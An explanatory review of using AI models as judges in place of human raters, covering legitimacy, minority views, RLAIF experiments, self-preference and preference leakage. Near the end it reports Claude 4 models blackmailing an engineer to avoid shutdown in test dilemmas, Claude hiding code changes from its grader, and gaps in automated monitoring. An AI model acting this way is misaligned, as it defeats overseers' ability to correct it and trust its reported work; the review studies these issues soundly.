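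Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, address this problem, along with the related one of raters who skip disturbing content. They ask an AI judge to rate each output as a person with given characteristics would, such as an older woman. They don't trust these persona ratings directly. The method has three steps:

1. The researchers train a model to predict human ratings from the rater's characteristics, the content and the persona rating.
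2. They use it to predict how the intended users would rate the outputs, and average the predictions.
3. They measure the model's errors on the real human ratings, give more weight to raters and content that the sample underrepresents, and add the weighted average error to the result.

The method is "doubly robust" because the estimate is valid if either the predictions or the weights are good enough. In simulations based partly on two real collections of ratings, PRISM and DICES, its confidence intervals remained reliable under more severe sampling bias than those of earlier methods. The researchers controlled both the bias and the quality of the persona ratings, so the results show that the method can work, but they don't show how well it would do with a real mismatch.

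Reweighting the sample to match the user base also assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate content alike in both groups. If older people who do paid rating work online are more comfortable with chatbots than older patients are, giving their ratings more weight won't show what the patients think.

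## Whether people's preferences should set the target of alignment

With enough calibration, an AI judge might predict what most people prefer more accurately than any one person could. Developers would still have to decide whether to make those predicted preferences the alignment target, meaning what they train a model to satisfy. That decision depends partly on who has the right to decide how models behave, not only on how accurate the judge is.

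### What a perfect election forecast leaves undecided

In Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, a supercomputer called Multivac has replaced elections. It picks a "voter of the year", interviews them briefly and decides who will run the country for the next year. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) use the story in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* to introduce a discussion of AI systems that estimate what the public wants.

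If Multivac always predicted the winner correctly, cancelling the election would put the same person in office, but without the voters having chosen them. An election gives the winner the right to govern and gives voters a regular chance to remove a government. Voters can also hear a forecast, dislike it and vote differently. And once elections stopped, nobody could check whether Multivac was still right.

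Coyne draws the same line between training labels that serve as evidence, which give developers a reason to believe something, and labels that carry authority, which give them a reason to act. If 100 pharmacists say that a dose is unsafe, their labels are evidence, and a more accurate source could replace them. As an example of a question that calls for authority, Coyne asks whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. The winner is a matter of fact, but Coyne thinks the public should have a say in how chatbots handle political controversies. Labels from a representative panel would then count as votes, and an AI judge would not have the panel's authority even if it predicted those labels perfectly.

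Even complete knowledge of individual preferences doesn't settle what a group wants. Suppose three people rank three styles of answer A, B, C, and two people rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by three votes to two. Under a Borda count, which gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, B gets seven points, A six and C two. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that standard training on many people's choices is equivalent to a Borda count. Such training could therefore favour B although most people prefer A. A judge that knew all five rankings still couldn't show whether majority vote or the Borda count was fairer.

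Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should draw on social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences, to help decide who gives feedback, what kind they give and how to combine it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) similarly describes alignment as a search for fair principles for including people's diverse values. Revel and Pénigaud go further, arguing that a public has no collective will independent of the procedure for expressing it. They would use AI summaries of opinion to help people reflect, but not to make binding decisions.

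### How accurate the predictions are

Models can already help measure group opinion. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian et al., 2026) asked people and language models what percentage of a group, such as women, would find an online comment toxic. It compared these estimates with the average answer of group members who judged the comment themselves. For women, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers.

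This is less impressive than it sounds, because a few answers are a poor guide to a group's average. If a share p of the group would call a comment toxic, the average of k people's yes-or-no answers has an expected squared error of

p(1 − p) / k

When p is 60% and k is four, this is 0.06, the same as for a model whose estimate is off by about 24 percentage points. With 50 people instead of four, the typical error falls to about seven points. Asking the same model repeatedly helps much less, because it gives nearly the same estimate each time.

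In a second data set, the model that Amin and colleagues tested made larger errors as the groups became more specific, and its errors were generally larger for racial groups that make up less of the population. People also predicted the difference between men's and non-binary people's reactions to a comment better than most models did. Amin and colleagues conclude that models can be better estimators of broad group averages when few human labels are available. They treat legitimacy as a separate question, and say that some decisions need the affected people to take part even if a model would estimate their views more accurately.

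### Reasons to keep asking people

One argument for keeping people's preferences as the target has three premises:

1. A chatbot's behaviour affects many people who had no part in designing it.
2. People have a claim to a say in decisions that affect them.
3. Predicting what people would say doesn't give them a say.

The second premise is too broad. Coyne thinks a developer may decide whether its chatbot sounds excited or neutral, because the product belongs to the developer and outsiders have no right to a say. The premise is more plausible for political controversies and for decisions that could seriously harm someone.

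One objection to the third premise is that people can appoint someone to act for them. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* imagines AI assistants that learn a person's political views and advocate for them. Some people might welcome this. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* cites a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, although only 31% of British respondents did. But a proxy gets its authority from the person who appoints it and can dismiss it. Chatbot users have not appointed a judge that a company trained on strangers' labels, and a majority that wanted such a judge could not consent for everyone else.

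Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that preferences also change as people learn, adapt to their circumstances and sometimes deliberately take up new values. A judge trained on old labels may miss these changes. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compared models with answers to a 2019 survey and could not establish whether the models reproduced the opinions of one period or a blend of several. New surveys can bring a judge up to date, so changing preferences are a reason to survey people regularly, but they don't require a human label for every item.

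The problem is harder when the model itself changes what people want. If users of a flattering chatbot come to expect flattery, a new survey may show that they prefer it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that nobody has a clear way to tell legitimate changes in values from illegitimate ones. Surveying people again is therefore necessary but may not be enough.

People also need to be able to contest predictions about themselves. Suppose a health chatbot gives 75-year-olds simplified answers because most people of that age prefer them. A retired doctor of that age who wants detailed answers can correct the prediction only if somebody asks what they prefer or listens when they object.

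Such corrections would be common now. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) compared three language models' predictions with 340 people's answers to two survey questions. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.14 to 0.43. An ordinary statistical model using six demographic facts reached 0.34 on one question and 0.48 on the other, and clearly beat the language models in four of six comparisons.

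The errors may also fall unevenly. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) found that models predicted people's choices between policy proposals more accurately for participants who were younger, liberal or more educated. If predictions replaced people's own answers, the views of older, less liberal or less educated people would be misreported more often. Better models may shrink this gap and make corrections rare, but anyone whose views a model still gets wrong would need a way to object.

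### What happens to minorities

Using the majority label as the target can exclude a minority's views even when an AI judge predicts every label correctly. Suppose 80% of raters find jokes about a certain accent harmless, while the 20% who have that accent find them demeaning. A judge that always predicts the majority view would score 100% against the pooled label and 80% against individual raters, but it would never agree with the raters who have the accent.

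Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to accept when those who lose one vote have a chance of winning others, but in the example the same people lose every time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most annotators are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a model trained on their labels will almost certainly cause harm.

Human labels don't prevent this if researchers pool them and discard the originals. He and colleagues call it a "ground-truth illusion" to treat a pool of conflicting judgments as the only correct answer. Researchers who keep each person's label can still find the dissenters. A judge that produces only the majority answer leaves no such record, so it would need to predict how people disagree as well as what most of them say.

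In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested how well models predict the majority label and how much people disagree. They used several data sets, including one of people's preferences between chatbot answers. On that data set, the best F1 score for predicting the majority label was 0.74, where 1 is perfect. But when models estimated what share of people would choose each answer, the disagreement they predicted had a correlation of at most 0.23 with the actual disagreement. Larger models predicted the majority better in 26 of 30 comparisons, but on the most divided items they estimated the split better in only 17 of 30.

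On chatbot answers where between a third and half of the raters dissented, the models' estimates in the best setting were off by 18 percentage points on average. Guessing 50% for every item would have been off by at most 17. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the models weren't told that the researchers had selected divided items, but it shows that they often missed a close split. A small model trained on thousands of human labels was off by nine points.

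These models are old, but newer studies found similar problems. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on labeling the emotions in 2,000 online comments. The models did well on emotions with obvious wording, such as gratitude, but the correlation between their uncertainty and people's disagreement was only 0.20 to 0.24. Most comments had just three to five human labels, so the measure of human disagreement was noisy, and even a perfect predictor would have scored below 1. A small model trained on human labels reached 0.47, though its training data may have included some of the same comments.

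Adding more models doesn't necessarily restore the missing views. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) asked 25 models how to act in everyday social situations. When people were almost evenly divided, many models chose the same action nearly every time. Ten models from different families also agreed with each other more than ten people did.

### Asking a model for the split

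However, a model's own answer can differ from its estimate of other people's answers. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) found that a model's answers tend to cluster on one or two options, while the percentages it gives when asked about public opinion are closer to the real ones. *Emulate or Estimate?* also found that chatbots gave well-calibrated estimates of opinion when asked directly, although they made the differences between demographic groups look about twice as large as they are.

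Recent models can also predict many of those differences. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on 382 differences between groups in opinion surveys. They got the direction right about 79% to 83% of the time, compared with 77% for a statistical model based on demographics. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that language models also disagree with each other more on political texts that divide people. Disagreement among models may therefore identify the items people disagree about, even if it understates how divided people are.

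Developers who care about minority views should ask an AI judge what percentage of people would prefer each answer, rather than treat the judge's own choice as a summary of opinion. They should also check its estimates against real panels. Opinions on survey topics may be easier to estimate than preferences between new chatbot answers, because published polls cover many of those topics.

Telling a judge to answer as a member of a demographic group is less reliable. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested 23 open models as judges of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. Without such instructions, the judges tended to agree most with White, college-educated annotators. The instructions increased their agreement with some groups but reduced it with others, especially minority groups.

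Even a perfect estimate of how people's preferences split wouldn't settle how much weight the minority should get. A developer could follow the majority, give more weight to the people whom an answer might hurt, or offer different settings to different users. Jury learning makes the choice explicit by letting developers decide which groups' labels count and in what proportion. These approaches belong to pluralistic alignment, which tries to serve people with conflicting values instead of averaging those values. Where everyone has to share one rule, people still have to decide whose views should count.

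### Reasons to look beyond stated preferences

Critics object to preferences as a target because a stated preference may be a poor guide to what is good for someone, or to what a model ought to do. Raters can be hasty, and confident writing can sway them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that raters may be answering a different question from the one that matters. In their example, most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories. Counting these answers is a reasonable way to estimate enjoyment, but it ignores the copyright holders, who might deserve a veto. People can also adapt their preferences to an oppressive or addictive environment, so satisfying those preferences may leave them worse off.

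Hasty answers are a reason to ask more carefully. Revel and Pénigaud describe deliberative polls, in which a representative sample of people learns about an issue, discusses it in small groups and answers questions before and after. A developer could run one on a disputed chatbot policy. The result would show what the public might think after reflection, which may differ from what it thinks now. The organisers would still choose the options. An AI judge might predict the result with less effort, but developers would need to run real deliberations to check its predictions.

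The critics have a stronger case when they object that paid annotators do not represent the public. Coyne argues that a lone annotator has no authority over a model's behaviour, but that a group can acquire some if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to accept its decisions. Few data sets come from representative samples, and developers seldom say they will be bound by the labels. OpenAI screened InstructGPT annotators for agreement with its researchers, which would defeat the purpose of representation because representatives must be free to disagree.

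This weakens the case for treating ordinary preference labels as votes, but it doesn't give authority to an AI judge that predicts those labels better. If the panel is unrepresentative, the remedy is to recruit one that represents the public. Coyne also warns developers against claiming that the public made a decision that the developers controlled, since this would shift the blame for any harm onto people who had little power to prevent it.

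The deepest objection is to combining preferences at all. Its main target is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which assumes that each person and the AI system have preferences that a utility function can represent, and that they share the same beliefs. If the system must also prefer x to y whenever everyone does, its utility function has to be a weighted sum of people's:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

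Harsanyi argued for equal weights, but a utility scale has no natural unit. Suppose Ann's utility is 10 for policy x and 0 for policy y, while Ben's is 0 for x and 4 for y. With equal weights, x wins by 10 to 4. Multiplying Ben's numbers by three leaves his preferences unchanged, yet y then wins by 12 to 10. Someone has to decide how Ann's gains compare with Ben's, because the theorem doesn't determine this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt the first assumption, because people may find some options impossible to rank.

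They propose aligning each system with norms that suit its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, for example, while a general assistant should respect its user's values without manipulating the user or harming others. They build on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argued in 2020 that an AI system should do what it morally ought to do, as individuals or society define this. They think much of what developers call preference learning already works this way. Annotators who pick the less harmful answer are applying a standard of harm, so their labels are information about that standard rather than the target of alignment.

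This view seems to favour AI judges, since a judge could apply a standard more accurately than a tired annotator, but somebody has to choose the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate it, which gives them authority over the rules instead of individual answers. When no real agreement exists, they also allow developers to use norms that people would agree to. If a model decided what people would have agreed to, it would be in Multivac's position again. Hypothetical agreement is therefore safest as a temporary measure that the affected people can later reject.

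### People write the rules and AI judges apply them

One possible compromise is for people to write the principles and an AI judge to apply them to individual answers. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares answers against a written list of principles, and developers use its choices for training. In a later variant, collective constitutional AI, an outside group chosen to be representative writes the principles. In another, inverse constitutional AI, a model extracts principles from people's labels.

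The compromise divides the choices roughly as follows:

| Choice | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|
| Which principles to include | The developer or a public panel |
| When to revise them | The developer or a public panel |
| Which model serves as the judge | The developer |
| What a word such as "harmful" covers | The judge, unless the authors define it |
| Which principle wins when two conflict | The judge, unless the authors rank them |
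| What to do in a case nobody foresaw | The judge |

Even when people write the principles, the AI judge that applies them can be left with much of the decision. Suppose the principles tell a chatbot to respect people's choices and to protect them from harm, and an 80-year-old asks for help planning a solo mountain climb against a doctor's advice. Both principles apply, but neither settles whether the chatbot should help, so the judge has to decide how much risk a person may choose to take. The people who wrote the principles might have expected to answer that kind of question themselves.

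When values conflict, current models might not choose as most people would. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) gave people and 23 leading models ten scenarios in which two values conflicted. In three of them, most of the models' choices went against the human majority. Two of these three involved autonomy, and in the third, the models favoured equity where people narrowly favoured honesty. In the other seven scenarios, the models chose the human majority's value in 87% to 99% of their responses, while 52% to 74% of people chose it. These were the models' own choices, so a judge with clear instructions might do better, but the results suggest how a judge could fill the gaps in vague instructions.

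Coyne points out that an AI judge's interpretation of a principle draws on its training text, and may reflect community standards, moral reasoning or both. Replacing the judge with a newer model could therefore change how a constitution works even if its wording stays the same.

The main advantage of written principles is that people can read and debate them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this makes political agreement easier, since the people involved can settle general requirements without negotiating every detail of training. Written principles also suit AI judges, which can apply a rule to far more answers than any human panel could read.

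To keep their authority over the rules, the people who wrote them need to see how the judge applies them. They could take a random sample of the cases it has judged, and cases on which different judges disagree, and decide each one before seeing the judge's verdict. If they would have helped the climber and the judge would not, the judge has misapplied the rules, even if its reasoning is more sophisticated than theirs. If they disagree among themselves, they can vote, or rewrite the principle so that it covers the next such case. Their labels would then be rulings on what the principles mean, provided the developer has agreed in advance to follow them.

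## What training loses when AI judgments replace human ones

If people write the principles and review only a sample of an AI judge's rulings, the judge supplies nearly all the labels that a model learns from. A mistake by the judge gives a model the wrong score in an evaluation, but in training it changes how the model behaves, and that model may then help train the next judge.

### Where a human objection drops out

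Training on AI labels can run as follows:

1. A developer trains a language model on text that people wrote, and then on people's labels.
2. The developer uses this model as a judge to compare new answers from a second model.
3. A reward model learns to predict the judge's choices. Alternatively, the judge scores each answer directly.
4. The developer adjusts the second model so that its answers earn higher scores.
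5. The adjusted model, or another model trained on its answers, becomes the judge for the next round.

Suppose the second model starts telling parents that a child's rash is nothing to worry about. If the judge learned from past ratings that people like reassurance, it prefers these answers at step 2, and training makes them more common. If people supplied the labels at that step, a nurse among the raters might object. By step 5, the next judge has learned from a model that reassures everyone, so it is even less likely to penalize such answers.

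Even in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people don't label every answer, because a reward model does the scoring. But as the trained model changes, developers can ask people to judge its new kinds of answers. An AI judge can label those answers too, but it applies standards it learned from older text and labels.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the switch as replacing the probability that people prefer one answer with the probability that an AI model does. A small bias in that probability can grow during training. Suppose that, between two otherwise equal answers, the labels favour the reassuring one a share p of the time. If the reward model reproduces this share and training reaches its optimum, then

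new odds of a reassuring answer = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

β sets how strongly training penalises departures from the original model. If p is 60%, β is 0.1 and the original model was equally likely to give either answer, the trained model gives the reassuring answer about 98% of the time.

The formula also applies to human labels, so much depends on whether other labels offset the bias. If half the labels came from people who favoured the plainer answer by 60% to 40%, the two biases would cancel. Adding a second AI judge with the same bias as the first would leave the bias unchanged.

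### The experiments of 2022 and 2023

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human labels for harmlessness but kept them for helpfulness. They started with an assistant trained only to be helpful, which often obeyed harmful requests. It answered 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, about 42,000 of them written by people and the rest by a model. It then criticised and rewrote each answer four times, each time using one of 16 principles drawn at random.

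The researchers trained a new model on the rewritten answers and had it produce pairs of answers to the same prompts. A language model chose the less harmful answer in each pair, again following a randomly chosen principle. The researchers then trained the reward model on these 182,831 AI labels and on 135,296 human labels for helpfulness.

Crowd workers then talked to the finished models and made 10,274 comparisons of their answers for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. They found the model trained on AI labels less harmful than one trained entirely on human labels. However, the models differed in more than the source of their labels. The human harmlessness labels came from an earlier project, whose raters had often rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". In the new comparison, Bai and colleagues told crowd workers to prefer an answer that explained its objections when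 both were equally harmless, which put the model trained on the earlier raters' labels at a disadvantage.

The researchers also noticed that too much training on AI labels made the model add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts. They reduced the problem by rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction. They warned that needing less human feedback makes it easier to deploy models that people have not thoroughly tested and observed.

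In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared AI and human labels more directly. They trained small models on labels from either people or PaLM 2 L, a much larger Google model, and compared both with a baseline that had neither kind of training. Human raters evaluated the results.

| | AI labels | Human labels | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 71% | 73% | |
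| Helpful answers preferred to the baseline's | 63% | 64% | |
| Answers rated harmless | 88% | 76% | 64% |

Raters preferred the model trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful answers. The only statistically significant difference was in harmlessness, which was scored without regard to usefulness, so an evasive answer would also pass. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

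PaLM 2 L matched human preferences between summaries 78% of the time, while people agreed with each other 73% to 77% of the time. But the 78% covers only pairs on which the human rater was highly confident, and those are probably easier to match. A much smaller AI labeller matched human preferences 63% of the time, yet in 68% of comparisons raters preferred summaries from a model trained on its labels to those from the baseline. Training may have averaged out many of the smaller labeller's random errors.

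Both experiments are good evidence that AI labels can replace many human labels as training data. They don't show that developers can stop using people as the final check, because the researchers relied on human ratings to know that the training had worked. Neither experiment repeated the loop over several generations of judges, so they also don't show whether errors build up. Lee, Phatale and colleagues recommend treating carefully trained human experts as the gold standard in fields such as medicine and law.

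### How Anthropic divides the work

Developers have since used AI judges for more than choosing between two answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how judges now score answers against lists of criteria, so that developers can use reinforcement learning on tasks with no checkable answer.

Anthropic uses both people and models in training. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists data generated by other models among the training sources and states that crowd workers help with "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* likewise lists both human annotation and synthetic data.

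The current constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), describes in detail the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from Claude. It lists "several Claude models" among its authors. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude uses its principles during training to criticise and revise its own answers.

Models also do much of the testing. Anthropic (2026) reports that a Claude model graded Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers to 1,350 pairs of political requests to check whether Sonnet 5.5 treated opposing views equally well. Another model reviewed about 4,100 simulated sessions for misleading behaviour, such as flattery or false claims to have finished a task.

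Anthropic still uses human labels in training, but Claude models now help write the principles and training examples for other Claude models, and help grade them. The system card's description of the training data doesn't give the proportions of human and AI feedback, so outsiders can't tell how much influence the human labels still have. Other companies may divide the work differently.

### Judges that favour their own answers

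If related models write and grade the answers, a preference for their own work could distort the results. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers with authorship hidden. The researchers measured self-preference as the difference between the rank a model gave its own answer and the average rank the other seven gave it. If a model ranks its own answer third and the others rank it fifth on average, its self-preference is two places.

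All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places on average, when the models ranked simulated consultations with patients.

Counting how often a judge picks its own answer confuses bias with quality, a weakness that *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) finds in earlier studies. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing ones, but the full panel also ranked it first overall. It ranked its answers 0.97 places higher than the other models did. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its answers above only 30.2% of competing ones, yet still ranked them 0.73 places higher than the other models did.

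Hiding the models' names doesn't remove self-preference. On a subset of 200 questions, it was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. Ansari and colleagues suggest that judges respond to familiar style, formatting or reasoning. Anthropic asked Claude to grade records of unacceptable behaviour, telling it that either Claude or another company's model had produced them. Mythos 5.1 was only 0.1 points out of 10 more lenient towards Claude, but the test measured only the effect of the name, so it could have missed a preference for familiar style.

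Doctors have not finished reviewing the medical answers, so the study can't yet show which judges ranked them correctly. Its findings also may not apply directly to training, where a judge often compares several answers from the same model. A bias that favoured all of those answers equally would not change their order. But if a judge ranks answers higher when they sound more like its own, training moves the model towards the judge's style, whether or not people like it.

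### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model that learned from the judge's own answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a smaller model on each set of answers, then asked the three large models to compare the trained copies.

Their leakage score measures how far a judge raises its own student's win rate above the student's average under two judges, as a share of that average. If a student wins 60% of comparisons when its teacher judges and 40% when the other judge does, the average is 50% and the score is 10/50, or 20%. The researchers average this score over the two students. With GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers and Mistral 7B as the student, the averaged score was 23.6%.

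The score was close to zero for GPT-4o paired with Llama. The two models may have judged each other's students fairly, but they may also have similar preferences, which a comparison between them can't reveal.

Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers:

| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
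| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the second row, one student learned from the judge's answers and a second learned from the first student's. The judge still favoured the second student, so the judge's preferences persisted through an extra generation of training. A developer could see scores rise in each generation and think the answers were getting better when they were becoming more like the judge's.

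Leakage was much lower, at 5.2%, when the large models only chose between answers and the student learned from those choices. This setup is closer to replacing human labels with AI ones. The lower figure suggests that letting models related to the judge write the training answers is riskier than letting them label answers. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as maths, and higher on subjective ones, such as writing.

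The bias is hard to detect by testing whether judges recognise their own students' answers. The large models could barely do so, although a small classifier identified which student had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Rewriting answers to remove their style roughly halved the leakage for one pair of teachers, from 17.5% to 9.0%.

Human labels can reveal the problem because they don't come from either teacher. Li and colleagues used comparisons that people had already labelled to measure how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured its related students than it wrongly favoured other models. The gap was 17.8 points. Changing the prompt didn't reduce it, but adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate calibration set reduced it to 7.3.

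### Blind spots that the judge and the model share

An AI judge can pass on gaps in its knowledge, as well as its tastes, to a model trained on its judgments. In 2025, Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats, whereas in the tests the models could also use software tools.

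Kutasov and colleagues first generated similar dilemmas and used an AI judge to select about 10,000 examples in which the assistant behaved well. Training on these reduced the rate of harmful actions only from 22% to 15%. Selecting examples with the reward model from Anthropic's human-feedback training worked even worse. They believe that this reward model, like Claude, was poorly calibrated on how to behave in such situations and so couldn't reliably pick out the examples Claude needed.

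More human labels of the same kind would not have fixed this, because the earlier human feedback had also concentrated on chats. AI-written data did much better. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote conversations in which users asked for advice about ethical dilemmas, then rewrote the replies to follow the relevant part of the constitution. Training on these conversations reduced harmful actions to about 1%, compared with 19% without the rewriting.

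People were still essential to this success. They designed the tests that exposed the problem and chose Sonnet 4 to write the data because the larger Opus 4 was more likely to misbehave. They also checked the results on different kinds of test, which mattered because training on dilemmas close to those in the original tests improved scores on those tests without reducing misbehaviour on other measures.

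An automated grader can also reward behaviour its designers never intended. During some training exercises, Anthropic saw Claude hide code changes from the system grading its work so that the work would pass. If nobody had inspected the records, the passing grades would have looked like progress.

Human feedback also trains faults into models. The raters in Anthropic's earlier project taught its assistant to be evasive, and raters elsewhere have rewarded flattery and errors stated assertively. Lee, Phatale and colleagues noticed that a model trained on human labels sometimes invented details in summaries, such as a writer's age, where a model trained on AI labels did not. But a blind check of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, so their observation is weak evidence that the AI labels were better.

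### People judging with AI help

Human labels are least useful when the work is too difficult for the raters. If a model writes a long program that a rater can't follow, the rater may reward neat formatting and a confident explanation while missing a serious bug. Replacing the rater with an AI judge may help, but then no person checks the result. A common proposal is to have an AI assistant help the rater find and understand possible errors.

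Bai and colleagues call this scaling supervision, and suggest that people and AI systems might supervise a model better together than either could alone. They add that the AI supervisor has to keep up with the abilities of the model it supervises and remain aligned with people's goals. They also warn that more automation can make decisions harder to understand.

Suppose a program has 100 bugs. A reviewer working alone would find 30 and an AI assistant would find 70. If they miss bugs independently, they would find 79 between them. But if the assistant shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the program, it might find only 40, and the pair would find 58. If the reviewer checks only what the assistant flags, the pair would find just those 40.

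The reviewer can therefore judge the errors that the assistant reports more independently than those it misses. If the assistant points to a bug, the reviewer can run the code and reject a false alarm, but if it reports nothing, the reviewer may approve the program without examining it. Even the reported errors need checking, because Bai and colleagues found that their model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated.

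Developers can protect some of this independence by asking people for a verdict before showing them the assistant's, and by keeping both. The assistant can also explain what a message contains without recommending a label, as in the privacy study by Tamber and colleagues.

Anthropic used AI-assisted review when it tested Mythos 5.1. Its monitoring flagged worrying records of the model's behaviour, and a Claude-based investigator compared the model's words and actions with signs of its internal state. Claude then grouped the findings for people to review. The reviewers could reject findings they thought were mistaken, but in this process they would not see records that the monitoring had failed to flag. A human review of a random sample of unflagged records would help estimate how often the monitoring misses misbehaviour, at least the kinds that people can recognise without help.
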